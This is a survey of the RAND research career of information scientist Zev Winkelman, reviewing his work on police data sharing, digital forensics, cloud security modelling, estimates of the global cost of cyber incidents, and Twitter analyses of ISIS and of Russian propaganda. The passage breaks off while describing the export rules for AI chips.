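# Zev Winkelman: career and research at RAND on security and technology policy

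## Education, posts and publication record

Zev Winkelman is an information scientist who has worked on computer security, digital evidence and social media analysis at RAND, a US nonprofit that researches public policy for governments, foundations and other clients. Readers interested in AI governance are most likely to see his name on RAND's working paper of 18 January 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper is about features built into AI chips that could help the United States enforce its export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go to certain countries or users. Winkelman is the last of seven authors listed on RAND's web page for the paper, which Longterm Wiki reproduces as *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

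RAND researchers work in teams, often on questions that a client or grant-maker has paid them to study, and each project belongs to one of the organisation's research divisions. Winkelman co-wrote *Counter-Radicalization Bot Research* (Marcellino, Magnuson and colleagues, 2020), a study of automated social media accounts. The US State Department and the Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office funded the study. The team worked in a policy centre of RAND's National Security Research Division, which runs a research institute for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other defence sponsors. It finished the research in August 2018, and RAND published the study in 2020, after the sponsor and a Defense Department office had reviewed the text for security. The date on a RAND cover can therefore be more than a year later than the research. RAND's publications carry a notice that they do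 not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

### Education and posts

*Improving Information-Sharing Across Law Enforcement*, a report on police databases, ends with a two-sentence biography of Winkelman (Hollywood and Winkelman, 2015). He was then an associate information scientist at RAND, specialising in big data analytics, social media and cyber security, and a core faculty member of the Pardee RAND Graduate School, now the RAND School of Public Policy. He had more than 15 years of experience in computer engineering and software development, and a master's degree in forensic computing and counterterrorism. Forensic computing is the recovery and examination of data from digital devices for use as evidence.

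The biography does not mention the university that awarded the degree, any other degree, Winkelman's employers during those 15 years, the date he joined RAND or the courses he taught. RAND's web pages for the later studies list authors by name only, without these details.

RAND gives the job title "information scientist" to researchers who work on computing, data and networks, and their work varies. According to their RAND staff profiles, Li Ang Zhang, a senior information scientist, applies machine learning and mathematical modelling to defence problems and built RAND's first research applications on large language models, while Jair Aguirre specialises in cyber security and AI and managed technology risk before joining RAND. Both are also professors at RAND's school, as are several heads of its research divisions, according to RAND's leadership list. It was therefore common to combine a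 research job at RAND with a faculty post, as Winkelman did in 2015.

It is unclear whether Winkelman still works at RAND. Longterm Wiki's copy of the chip-paper page links the names of Daniel Gonzales, Prateek Puri and Michael Vermeer to staff profiles, but links those of Winkelman, Gabriel Kulp, Everett Smith and Lennart Heim to author pages in RAND's publications section. This would be consistent with his having left the staff, but the links are weak evidence and don't show when he might have left.

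### Publications and author order

Winkelman's main dated publications at RAND run from 2015 to 2024:

- September 2015: Hollywood and Winkelman review the obstacles to sharing data between police computer systems.
- 2015: Gonzales, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Cloud-Trust*, estimate how well cloud computing systems withstand skilled, well-funded attackers.
- 2016: a RAND team maps the supporters and opponents of the armed group ISIS on Twitter.
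- 2018: a RAND team sets out a method for estimating the global cost of cyber incidents.
- 2018: Todd Helmus and seven colleagues study Russian propaganda on social media in Eastern Europe.
- July 2019: Scobell, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2019), in *Netizen Opinion and China's Foreign Policy*, analyse what Chinese internet users wrote about North Korea.
- 2020: Marcellino and colleagues assess whether the US government should use social media bots against extremist recruitment.
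- January 2024: Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues examine hardware limits on exported AI chips.

Winkelman's publications also include *Digital Forensics Compute Cluster (DFORC2)*, an undated paper by Gonzales, Winkelman and colleagues on a tool for processing digital evidence. Automatic counts are a poor guide to the total. The Rankless profile *Zev Winkelman*, drawn from the open database OpenAlex, lists 17 scholarly papers under the name, at least one of them in the journal *Human Pathology*. The operators of Rankless warn that the underlying data can vary in how authors are distinguished, and the pathology article may well be someone else's.

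Winkelman's name comes last on many papers, in large part because of alphabetical order. His position is therefore not evidence that he headed the group, as last place often is in laboratory science. *Cloud-Trust* lists its five authors alphabetically. The *Asia Policy* article on North Korea lists its lead author first and the other four in alphabetical order, and the last four names on the chip paper (Heim, Puri, Vermeer, Winkelman) are also alphabetical. The bot study and the Russian study do not use alphabetical order, but he is still last of seven authors on the first and last of eight on the second, according to the publication list in RAND's *Elizabeth Bodine-Baron*.

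Unlike the others, the paper on digital evidence lists Winkelman second of six authors, ahead of three colleagues whose surnames come earlier in the alphabet. This order suggests that he did a larger share of the work, but it does not show which parts he did. The police report has only two authors, but its closing notes name John Hollywood as project leader and do not specify how he and Winkelman divided the research or the writing. A finding in any of these works is therefore best credited to the whole team.

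### Police data and digital evidence

Two kinds of computer system are central to US police work. Records management systems hold an agency's case histories, and computer-aided dispatch systems hold the calls it receives and its responses to them. Hollywood and Winkelman asked why officers still had such trouble getting data from other agencies' systems. Their report's subtitle, *Why Can't We Know?*, echoes *Why Can't We Talk?*, a well-known 2005 guide to the same problem in radio communication. They drew on practitioner panels, interviews, focus groups, police conferences held between 2011 and 2015, and existing technical standards.

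Their map of the connections that agencies want has two hubs, the local records and dispatch systems, with more than 50 interfaces to and from them. Standards covered only a fraction of these interfaces, and some overlapped or conflicted. Part of the reason is that police share data for two purposes. Routine exchanges, such as a dispatch request or a query to a federal crime database, work best with fixed common formats. Analysts looking for patterns combine video, sensor feeds and social media posts, and are likely to do so in ways that no agreed format covers yet.

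Money was the other obstacle. Some software companies had little reason to support common standards because they earned a good part of their income from building custom interfaces. Others objected to the cost and expertise that standards require, while still others saw easy sharing as a selling point. Hollywood and Winkelman advised police agencies to use their buying power by requiring compliance with standards and easy data export in their requests for proposals, and by testing a product's sharing abilities before signing a contract. For the longer term, they proposed a master data model, a common description of data elements that several standards use, along with software kits to help developers apply it. Security was harder to address because, although federal policies existed, an agency might have to change its software's default settings and keep checking that users complied. Much of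 the evidence on vendors comes from practitioners' and companies' own reports, which identify obstacles but don't measure how much each one costs.

DFORC2, the tool for digital evidence, is the closest match to Winkelman's training in forensic computing. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, explains the need for such tools in *New Approaches to Digital Evidence Acquisition and Analysis*. Copying a one-terabyte drive bit for bit takes about 11 hours, and in 2014 publicly funded crime laboratories had a backlog of 7,800 cases involving digital forensics. That year the institute funded two projects, one at Grier Forensics on copying drives and one at RAND on analyzing their contents.

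The RAND team split the loading and processing of evidence into parallel steps. An examiner can run DFORC2 on a single server or on machines rented from Amazon Web Services. On the rented machines, a program called Kubernetes adds computers to the cluster or removes them as the load changes.

Outside evaluators then tried the tool and recommended improvements. They reported in RT&E Center's *DFORC2 Evaluation, Final Report, Version 1.0* (2018) that they could not replicate RAND's results for evidence processing, because DFORC2 was still a prototype and needed significant development before they could have a working installation. RAND's performance figures were therefore not independently confirmed, although the failed installation is not evidence that they were wrong. Whether the figures were wrong or only unconfirmed may have mattered little to a crime laboratory with a backlog, since it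 would have faced the same installation work.

### Social bots and Chinese microblogs

Recruiters for groups such as ISIS look for susceptible people in open discussion on social media and then move the conversation to private channels, which leaves little time for anyone else to step in. In the bot study, Marcellino and colleagues asked whether the US government could and should use bots (software that runs social media accounts in place of people or alongside them) to reach those people in time. They interviewed specialists from industry, government and universities, reviewed the law, the ethics and the technical literature, and in 2017 carried out case studies of earlier bot campaigns.

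From this they built a scheme for judging proposed bot programmes and applied it to 12 hypothetical ones, rating each for technical feasibility, risk to ordinary users, risk to the builder and potential impact. Among bots meant to influence people, the team thought two types were the most practicable: "matchmaker" bots, which put people at risk of recruitment in touch with communities that could support them, and "prompter" bots, which suggest replies on an internal screen. Among bots meant to disrupt extremist networks, it preferred "exposer" bots, which openly identify fake accounts. For gathering intelligence, it judged bots that befriend accounts to see their private profile data more feasible than bots that pose as recruits to enter closed networks.

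These ratings are judgments in three colour bands, and the team cautioned that any real verdict would depend on the details of an operation. They reflect the technology of 2018, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used. The team thought bot technology was about midway through its development and expected the next generation to move from text to audio and video.

The legal and ethical advice is less dated. Marcellino and colleagues argued that the government should not use a bot to do anything that would be illegal or unethical without one. They thought that giving a bot a false human identity heightened the concerns, and that spreading false information raised serious ones. Many platforms restrict bots in their terms of service, so the team suggested asking for permission before deployment. They also warned that a US programme, even a purely domestic one, could set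 a precedent that made similar conduct by other states seem normal. Some of the 12 programmes are hard to reconcile with this advice because they depend on the target not knowing what the account is. The team acknowledged the trade-off between effectiveness and transparency and left it to be settled case by case.

Earlier research on Chinese attitudes to North Korea had concentrated on debates among the elite. Scobell and four colleagues instead used social media as a record of public opinion. They collected thousands of Chinese-language posts from 2015 on Sina Weibo, China's leading microblog, and found four recurring narratives. Users ridiculed North Korea and its leader Kim Jong-un, criticised China by drawing unflattering parallels with its neighbour, weighed the legacy of the Korean War, and discussed the security problem that North Korea poses for China.

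The views in these posts conflicted with the official Chinese account, in which the two states are old comrades tested in battle. They did resemble what the elite were saying, with more nuance and context. Officials may attend to public opinion, the public may follow elite debate, or both may react to the same events. Posts from one platform in one year cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper called the impact of online opinion on this part of China's foreign policy difficult to assess.

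## Measuring cloud security and the cost of cyber incidents

Winkelman co-wrote two RAND studies that quantify cybersecurity risks and losses. Cloud-Trust (2015) estimates how likely a skilled attacker is to reach valuable data in a cloud computing system, and a 2018 report estimates what cyber incidents cost the world economy. Both studies used models with partly estimated inputs because records of cyber incidents are incomplete. Some intrusions go unnoticed, and many victims don't disclose the ones they detect.

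### Cloud-Trust

An organisation that buys infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents computing capacity from a cloud provider instead of housing its own machines. It usually rents a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical computer and separates them from the hardware. *Pouring Cloud Virtualization Security Inside Out* (2014) explains that this separation lets an operator copy a virtual machine as an image on disk, save a snapshot to restore later, or move the machine to other hardware while it is running.

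Renting is cheaper and more flexible than owning, but the customer, or tenant, gives up some control over sensitive data. The tenant also shares equipment with other tenants, without knowing how many there are or who they are, and one of them may be hostile. Stored machine images are another weak point, since anyone who can read an unprotected image has the machine's contents without breaking into the machine.

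The threat model in Cloud-Trust centres on the advanced persistent threat, a skilled, well-funded attacker, often a state, that tries to enter a system and stay there unnoticed. Gonzales and colleagues first drew up a reference architecture, a general plan of a cloud that includes a wide range of security controls and recommended practices. They then assessed four IaaS architectures, each shared by several tenants and with a different set of controls. The model's scores describe confidentiality (whether outsiders can read the data) and integrity (whether they can alter it).

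The calculation appears to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the chance of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *ThreatPro* (2022), a paper on cloud threat analysis, describes such a network, which follows attack paths through a cloud reference model and has the same two security goals. An attack path is a sequence of steps, such as getting into the cloud, finding the target and copying its data. The chance of completing a path is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

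A small example shows how the numbers combine. All of its probabilities are invented. Suppose an attacker can reach the data in two ways:

- Through the network: get a foothold in the same cloud (0.8), find the target's running virtual machine (0.5) and break into it (0.5). The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- Through storage: steal a provider administrator's login (0.3) and read the target's unencrypted image on disk (0.9). The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

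If the two routes are independent, the attacker fails only when both fail, so the chance of penetration is 1 − (0.80 × 0.73), or about 42 percent. If network controls cut the chance of finding the machine to 0.1, the network route's chance of success falls to 0.04, but the overall chance is still about 30 percent because the storage route remains open. If stronger login controls and encryption also cut the chance of success at both storage steps to 0.1, the overall chance drops to about 5 percent.

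Gonzales and colleagues found a high probability that an attacker would compromise high-value data in a cloud with minimal controls, and a much lower probability in a cloud with defence in depth, or several layers of protection. Their layered design protected stored images, tightened administrator access for both the provider and the tenant, and made it harder to survey the network and discover running machines.

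Gonzales and colleagues present the scores as estimates, and the invented example suggests that errors in the inputs can make a score inaccurate without changing how the two designs rank. If the three defences each left a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chance of penetration would more than double, from about 5 percent to about 12, but it would still be far below the other design's 42 percent. A ranking is often what a buyer needs, although it becomes unreliable when two architectures score close together. Checking the scores against real attacks would be hard because attackers try to leave no record.

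The simple formula also assumes that the two routes are independent, so it gives the wrong answer if one stolen login opens both. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause like this, but somebody then has to estimate another conditional probability. According to *ThreatPro*, models of this type also treat attack paths as fixed and assume that a running system creates no new connections. But clouds are built to change while they run, and moving a live virtual machine to other hardware can give it new neighbours and perhaps open a path that was not on the diagram.

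### The global cost of cyber incidents

In 2018 RAND published *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk*, by Paul Dreyer and six co-authors, including Winkelman. Existing estimates varied widely, and the team wanted a method whose assumptions others could see and change. *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018) provides the method as an Excel tool, which RAND had updated to version 1.2 by September 2020.

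The method begins with value at risk, the economic value that each industry in each country stands to lose. Deloitte's *Cyber Value at Risk in the Netherlands* traces the cyber version of this idea to a World Economic Forum initiative launched in 2011. In finance, the term refers more narrowly to a loss that a portfolio should not exceed at a stated probability. RAND's use of the term does not specify a probability.

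The team next estimated direct cost, the loss to the organisations that an attack hits. They divided each industry's wealth into types of financial exposure, including intellectual property, capital assets and income, and estimated what fraction of each an attack could reach and how much of that it would destroy or steal. As a hypothetical example, if an industry holds $100 billion of intellectual property, and an attack can reach 20 percent of it and destroys or steals 5 percent of that portion, the direct cost is $1 billion.

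Systemic cost is the damage that spreads to other industries. The team estimated it with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, using data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covering more than 60 countries. In an invented example, an industry loses $100 million of output and so buys $40 million less from its suppliers, who in turn buy $16 million less from theirs. If the same proportion holds at every round, the losses add up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $167 million, of which about $67 million is systemic.

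The team ran the model with several sets of inputs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three versions. One of them uses data on past incidents instead of the exposure calculation.

| Source of the distinctive inputs | Direct cost | Direct plus systemic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte analysis of about 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
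| Financial filings of 4,447 publicly traded companies | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| About 900 incidents from 2005 to 2015 in the Advisen database | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

RAND expressed the range of total costs as 1.1 to 32.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Most of this spread comes from the direct cost estimates, which vary 24-fold across the versions. Adding systemic costs with input-output tables brings each total to between 2.9 and 3.4 times the direct cost, which widens the range in dollars but changes it little in proportion.

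Most of the gap between the two lower estimates comes from how much of firms' assets they count as vulnerable. Both use the same Deloitte figures for how much of a vulnerable asset an attack would destroy. The version based on Dutch figures counts only a fraction of each type of asset as vulnerable. The version based on company filings estimates what firms own from research spending, total assets and net income, and counts all of it. RAND's report gave a cornfield as an example of what this would include. The change raises direct cost almost twelvefold.

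The highest estimate has a different problem, which is that it relies on incidents serious enough for someone to record in a database like Advisen's. For each recorded incident, the team calculated the cost as a share of the victim's revenue. It then applied such shares to the output of whole industries, and repeated this with many random samples of incidents to get a range. Even among recorded incidents, a few very expensive ones account for most of the cost. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cites an earlier analysis of 921 Advisen incidents in which the average cost was $7.84 million and the median was $250,000.

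Costs vary just as widely as a share of revenue. Of the 12 large incidents whose costs CISA collected itself, nine cost the victim less than 1 percent of a year's revenue. The 2013 breach at the retailer Target cost 0.41 percent, while the 2015 breach at the dating site Ashley Madison cost 11.74 percent. For an industry with $1 trillion in annual sales, Target's percentage would imply a loss of about $4 billion and Ashley Madison's about $117 billion.

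Lukosiute and colleagues also point out that the two exposure-based versions don't include the probability of an attack. They estimate what the world could lose if attacks on all the identified exposures succeeded, not what it loses in a normal year. The GovAI team has very low confidence in any of the three versions as a measure of actual losses, and adds that the RAND team never aimed to measure those. That last point is a little generous, because RAND's abstract introduces the range as "the global cost of cyber crime", which a reader could easily take to mean money already lost.

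According to the abstract, however, the results are "highly sensitive to input parameters", and both the frequency and the cost of incidents are very uncertain. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, reprinted the abstract with a short assessment in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* (2018). He called the study "the best work I've seen at trying to put a number on this" and described its results as "all over the map". He disclosed that he had advised the project, so his praise is not fully independent. He was also praising the method, and could still think the range of estimates is too wide to guide a budget.

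CISA wanted loss figures that could help the US government decide how much to spend on cyber security, and it compared RAND's results for the United States with those of other studies. The RAND simulation estimated annual US losses at $27.8 billion at the 25th percentile, $241.9 billion at the median, $665 billion at the 75th percentile and $7.71 trillion at the 95th. The 95th percentile figure, about 40 percent of the US economy in 2017, was the highest national estimate in CISA's review and exceeded the highest estimates for the whole world. The median was much closer to other estimates, such as the White House Council of Economic Advisers' 2018 range of $57 billion to $109 billion.

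CISA concluded that none of the existing national totals could serve as a baseline for weighing costs against benefits. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude, and some publishers had changed their own figures drastically from one edition to the next. Past incidents are also a poor guide to future ones because attackers adapt. CISA preferred to build estimates up from individual incidents, but still thought the totals useful as a check on them. An agency also needs to know what share of the loss a particular defence would prevent, which it could not learn from even a perfect total.

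### Later estimates

Welburn and Strong, who co-wrote the 2018 report with others, returned to systemic risk in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (2021). They started from an incident at a single firm and used input-output analysis to estimate how the losses would spread through the economy, then compared the result with a case whose damage was already known. This ties the calculation to a specific event, unlike the global totals, but one case can't show how accurate the model would be for others.

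The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes data on past cyber losses as sparse and in some cases deliberately hidden, and says that many studies use hypothetical scenarios instead. Most of those scenarios are hard to compare with one another.

The RAND figures are now best treated as historical estimates. After reviewing 27 estimates, Lukosiute and colleagues put the worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their total consists of about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in direct losses and response costs for businesses and other institutions, and $100 billion in spending on defence. It covers different harms from RAND's, since it includes online fraud against individuals, which RAND left out, and omits indirect losses such as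 stolen intellectual property and interrupted business.

The new estimate uses surveys of victims, which avoid much of the bias in databases of famous incidents, but it still involves guesses. For the business figure, the GovAI team began with a 2025 UK government survey in which 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack. Of those, 16 percent suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. This comes to about $726 per business.

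The survey asked only about the cost of the worst incident, so the team multiplied it by three to cover a whole year, a figure it called a subjective judgement. It then scaled the result up to all UK businesses with employees, the public sector and the world, which gives roughly $176 billion before rounding. The total would be about $59 billion if only the worst incident counted, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year were equally costly. The team rejected both extremes, which is reasonable because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage, but the choice of multiplier alone could change the estimate twentyfold.

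The GovAI team wanted a baseline for judging whether AI makes cybercrime worse. By its estimates, a rise of about 20 percent would cost another $100 billion a year, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would consider stronger safeguards. The team concluded that the available data are too incomplete to show such a gradual increase directly, and suggested looking for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

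## Analysing political conflict on social media

Two RAND teams that included Winkelman used large collections of tweets to identify the supporters and opponents of a cause. One studied Arabic-language arguments about ISIS, and the other Russian propaganda in Eastern Europe. Both combined software that finds groups of connected accounts with software that finds each group's distinctive words.

### Supporters and opponents of ISIS

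In *Examining ISIS Support and Opposition Networks on Twitter*, Bodine-Baron, Helmus and colleagues (2016) searched Twitter's full archive for 35 Arabic variants of two names for ISIS, "Islamic State" and "Daesh". They did this through a contract with the data company DataSift. The search covered July 2014 to April 2015, although the report's charts run to the end of May. It returned more than 23 million tweets, including retweets, from 771,321 accounts.

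The team treated the name an account used for ISIS as a sign of political stance. ISIS began calling itself "the Islamic State" when it declared a caliphate in June 2014. Many of its critics in the Middle East preferred "Daesh", a term ISIS disliked, which is an acronym of its earlier Arabic name. The team took all the accounts that used one of these two names in more than 80 percent of their tweets and compared the vocabulary of the two groups.

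This comparison is a form of lexical analysis, the statistical study of word choice. RAND's software counts how often each word occurs in two sets of text and scores the difference:

L = 2 × [a × ln(a / A) + b × ln(b / B)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two sets, and A and B are the expected counts if the word were equally common in both. Suppose a word occurs 30 times in one set of 1,000 words and 10 times in another. Equal use would give 20 in each, so the score is about 10.5, above the 6.63 needed for statistical significance. The score grows with the amount of text, so the same proportions in two sets of 100,000 words would give about 1,050. The team had 383 million words, enough to make even trivial differences statistically significant, so it considered only words that scored above 16,000.

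The vocabularies differed as expected. Accounts that preferred "Islamic State" wrote of "soldiers of the caliphate" and repeated ISIS slogans, while those that preferred "Daesh" wrote of "dogs of Baghdadi", a reference to the group's leader. There were exceptions, such as an obscene hashtag about Baghdadi that was unusually common among the supposed supporters.

On this basis the team counted 471,492 accounts opposed to ISIS and 75,946 in favour, or about six to one. On a typical day about 20,000 opponents and 2,000 supporters were active, or ten to one. *The Islamic State's Battle for the Global Twittersphere* (2015), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, also found far more anti-ISIS than pro-ISIS content in 28 million tweets from February to July 2015.

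ISIS supporters were outnumbered but posted more per account. The RAND report gives averages of 60 tweets a day for supporters and 40 for opponents, a lead of 50 percent, but these can't be daily figures. At that rate, 20,000 opponents would have produced all 18.8 million anti-ISIS tweets in less than a month. The figures match the average total per account for the whole period. The 75,946 supporters posted 4.5 million tweets, about 59 each, and the 471,492 opponents posted 18.8 million, about 40 each. Dividing daily tweets by the number of accounts active on a typical day gives roughly seven per supporter and three per opponent, so the daily lead was probably larger than 50 percent.

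### How reliable the two names are

The vocabulary comparison shows that the two groups differ on average, but it gives no error rate for individual accounts. Bodine-Baron and colleagues cite results from Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2015), who had already tried a similar rule in *#FailedRevolutions* on a smaller sample with more manual checking. Where accounts favoured the full name, 93.1 percent of the tweets supported ISIS and 1.2 percent opposed it. "Daesh" was a weaker sign, with 77.3 percent of the tweets opposing ISIS, 7.5 percent supporting it, and the rest neutral or spam.

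An error of 7.5 percent matters when one group is so much larger than the other. If it applied to RAND's accounts, about 35,000 accounts classed as opponents would belong to supporters. Correcting for this and the other errors would lower the ratio of opponents to supporters from six to one to about 3.4 to one. This is only a rough guide, because the error rates are for tweets rather than accounts and come from a sample with a 70 percent threshold. Magdy and colleagues found a ratio of four to one in their sample.

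The RAND team found that the rule clearly failed in one community in its data, a group of 55,439 accounts concerned with Saudi Arabia. About 80 percent regularly used "Daesh" and only 6 percent "Islamic State", yet the dominant content favoured ISIS. Supporters may have used "Daesh" hashtags to put their messages in front of opponents. Some pro-ISIS accounts also held prominent positions in the network. The team concluded that the rule works as a rough guide and that analysts should combine it with other methods.

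Other people could also end up in the wrong group. A journalist might use the official name out of neutrality, and a supporter of al-Qaeda might reject ISIS without rejecting violent extremism. The two counts add up to 547,438 accounts, which leaves about 224,000, or 29 percent, without a stance. The report says few accounts used both names, but it doesn't fully explain this gap.

### Communities and connections

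The team drew a network in which each point is an account and each link represents one account's mentions or retweets of another. It then used community detection to find groups whose members mention one another more often than they mention outsiders.

In an example network of six accounts, A, B and C all mention one another, as do D, E and F, and the only other link joins C to D. Six of the seven links, or 86 percent, fall within a trio, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The difference, 0.36, is the modularity of this division. Putting all six accounts in one group would give a modularity of zero. The algorithm merges accounts into groups step by step to raise modularity.

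The first run produced 21,442 communities, many with only one or two members. The team narrowed these to 36 with more than 100 members each. They then treated each community as a single point and ran the algorithm again, which sorted the 36 into four large groups. The team used lexical analysis to label the groups.

| Group | Accounts | Distinctive content |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni states | 379,778 | Mostly against ISIS; divided by country |
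| Shia | 115,934 | Condemned ISIS and linked it with Saudi Arabia |
| Syrian mujahideen | 79,480 | Backed rebels against the Syrian government; divided over ISIS |
| ISIS supporters | 72,457 | Religion, belonging, threats to Islam and appeals to spread messages |

Network analysis measures the position of each account or community. One measure, betweenness centrality, counts the pairs of other points that a point lies between. In the six-account example, C lies between six pairs, since A and B can reach D, E and F only through it, while A lies between none. In the Twitter network, the Syrian mujahideen connected ISIS supporters with the Shia group and some Sunni communities, so the team thought the mujahideen might be able to influence ISIS supporters.

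That inference is uncertain because a mention can be hostile. One small community, which the team labelled "ISIS Provocateurs", had unusually frequent contact with ISIS supporters because its members were insulting them.

### Recommendations on ISIS

Bodine-Baron and colleagues recommended that research institutions keep using the two names to track support and that the US State Department offer social media training to opponents of ISIS. They also advised governments to tailor messages to each community, since a theme such as Egyptian nationalism would mean little elsewhere. RAND's follow-up paper, *Empowering ISIS Opponents on Twitter*, draws on commercial marketing and proposes finding influential opponents and giving them training and material to share.

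The team acknowledged several risks. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates were among the opponents of ISIS, so trainers would have to choose their partners carefully. Open US messaging would probably fail because the United States had little credibility in the region. The team also recommended publicising ISIS atrocities, since opponents' activity had surged in February 2015 after ISIS released a video of its fighters burning a Jordanian pilot alive. But extreme violence was part of the group's image, so publicity could help ISIS.

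The team also urged Twitter to continue suspending accounts. The number of supporters active each day fell from about 2,000 in early April 2015 to about 1,300 at the end of May, during a wave of suspensions, but the team could not separate the effect of the suspensions from a possible reaction to the pilot's murder. Suspensions would lower the count even if nobody had changed their mind, because suspended accounts cannot post.

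Evidence from English-language accounts gives the recommendation some support. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* found that between June and October 2015 suspensions kept the network of ISIS supporters from growing and sharply reduced the reach of repeatedly suspended users. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that Twitter had removed more than 360,000 accounts since 2015. The RAND team expected suspensions to push some users to less public channels and saw this as an advantage, although it would also make those users harder to study.

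### Russian propaganda in Eastern Europe

An office of the US Defense Department paid for the second study. In *Russian Social Media Influence*, Helmus, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2018) collected Russian-language tweets on every subject, because they had no pair of names to search for. They got 22.8 million tweets, written between May and July 2016, from GNIP, a data company owned by Twitter. The tweets came from 512,143 accounts whose profiles placed them in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus, Ukraine or Moldova.

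Community detection found 7,773 communities, and a Russian linguist examined the distinctive words of ten that were central to the network. Several were about pop music, sport or gadgets. Two campaigned over the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. One consisted of 40,942 "pro-Russia activists", who used slogans such as #CrimeaIsOurs, and the other of 38,783 "pro-Ukraine activists", many of whom were exposing Russian propaganda.

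The labels describe what the accounts posted, not who controlled them. An automated test on a sample of about 2,000 accounts from each side classed 8 percent of the pro-Russian accounts and 5 percent of the pro-Ukrainian ones as bots. The test could not identify people whom the Russian state paid to post, and the team did not determine the extent of state sponsorship.

The team then measured how common the pro-Russian style of language was elsewhere, using a method it called resonance analysis. The software gives each word a score for how strongly it distinguishes one set of accounts from another, then averages the scores over everything an account has written. If an account has written 1,000 words, and 50 of them score 40 while the rest score zero, its average is 2.

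To qualify, an account had to favour the topics of the conflict more than the general public did, and its wording had to be closer to the pro-Russia activists' than to their opponents'. The second test was needed because activists on opposite sides discuss the same subjects and sound more like each other than like everyone else.

The team applied both tests to panels of 2,200 to 2,600 accounts in each of eight places, using tweets from August 2015 to May 2016. About 20 percent of the accounts in Crimea matched, although the report's summary gives 15 percent. The figure was about 15 percent in Donetsk and generally below 5 percent in Kyiv and Riga. In Minsk, it was around 10 percent at most for much of the period.

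Helmus and colleagues have stronger evidence than the ISIS study because they checked individual accounts. A Russian-language expert rated 60 accounts without knowing how the software had classified them. The report gives an accuracy of 71 percent for positive predictions and 90 percent for negative ones. However, only 15 of the 60 accounts had passed both tests, and all the ratings came from one person.

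Even a small error rate could distort the low figures. When the team set its threshold for wording, 4 percent of known pro-Ukraine activists were misclassified as pro-Russian, though the share is 11 percent in another table of the report. Error could therefore account for much of the match in Kyiv or Riga, but it less easily explains the gap between those cities and Crimea.

Local vocabulary may also cause errors. People in Donetsk may write about its separatist government because they live under it, and may share local news without agreeing with it. The team treated the higher rates in areas of Russian influence as a sign that the method worked, but local vocabulary could explain part of this pattern. The comparison with pro-Ukraine activists, who also wrote about Crimea and eastern Ukraine, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

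The team also interviewed more than 40 experts and officials to inform its policy advice. Many Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia got their news from television controlled by Moscow, and some were not citizens of the country where they lived. The team recommended labelling or blocking propaganda quickly, teaching people to recognise false news, and paying for better Russian-language journalism and entertainment. It also wanted Western governments to explain their case more clearly and to track Russian campaigns, possibly with resonance analysis. When it announced the study, RAND (2018) warned that heavy-handed anti-Russian messages could backfire because people in the region were sceptical of Western propaganda.

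### Limits of Twitter data

Neither study can show what share of a population held a view. According to figures cited in the ISIS report, 6.5 percent of Saudis and 0.6 percent of Egyptians were active Twitter users, and only about 37 percent of users in the Arab world were women. In the Russian study, Twitter reached only 2 percent of people in Estonia and 14 percent in Ukraine, where the Russian network VKontakte reached 66 percent.

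Counting accounts would also overstate the number of ISIS supporters, who often kept spare ones in case of suspension. Spam made up 11 percent of the tweets in the Sunni group. Fewer than 1 percent of the tweets in the ISIS study carried a location, so its maps are weak evidence of where supporters lived. The data exclude people who read without posting or who avoided the subject out of fear.

Repeating the studies would now be harder. Both teams relied on commercial access to Twitter's full archive. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, so a new team would probably need a paid licence, and the licence's cost and terms would determine whether a project of this size was possible. With access, researchers could apply the same methods to current posts. They probably could not rebuild the ISIS data set, because many of the supporters' accounts were suspended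 and posts from suspended accounts are generally no longer available.

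## Hardware limits on exported AI chips

Winkelman co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page study of whether the United States could relax an export rule for AI chips with built-in limits. The Commerce Department had asked the public that question three months before the paper appeared.

### The October 2023 rules

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. The rules applied to powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives their speeds as 400 GB/s for the A800 and 300 GB/s for the H800.

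The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by judging chips on computing power instead. Chips above certain limits fall under classification 3A090, and computers or circuit assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

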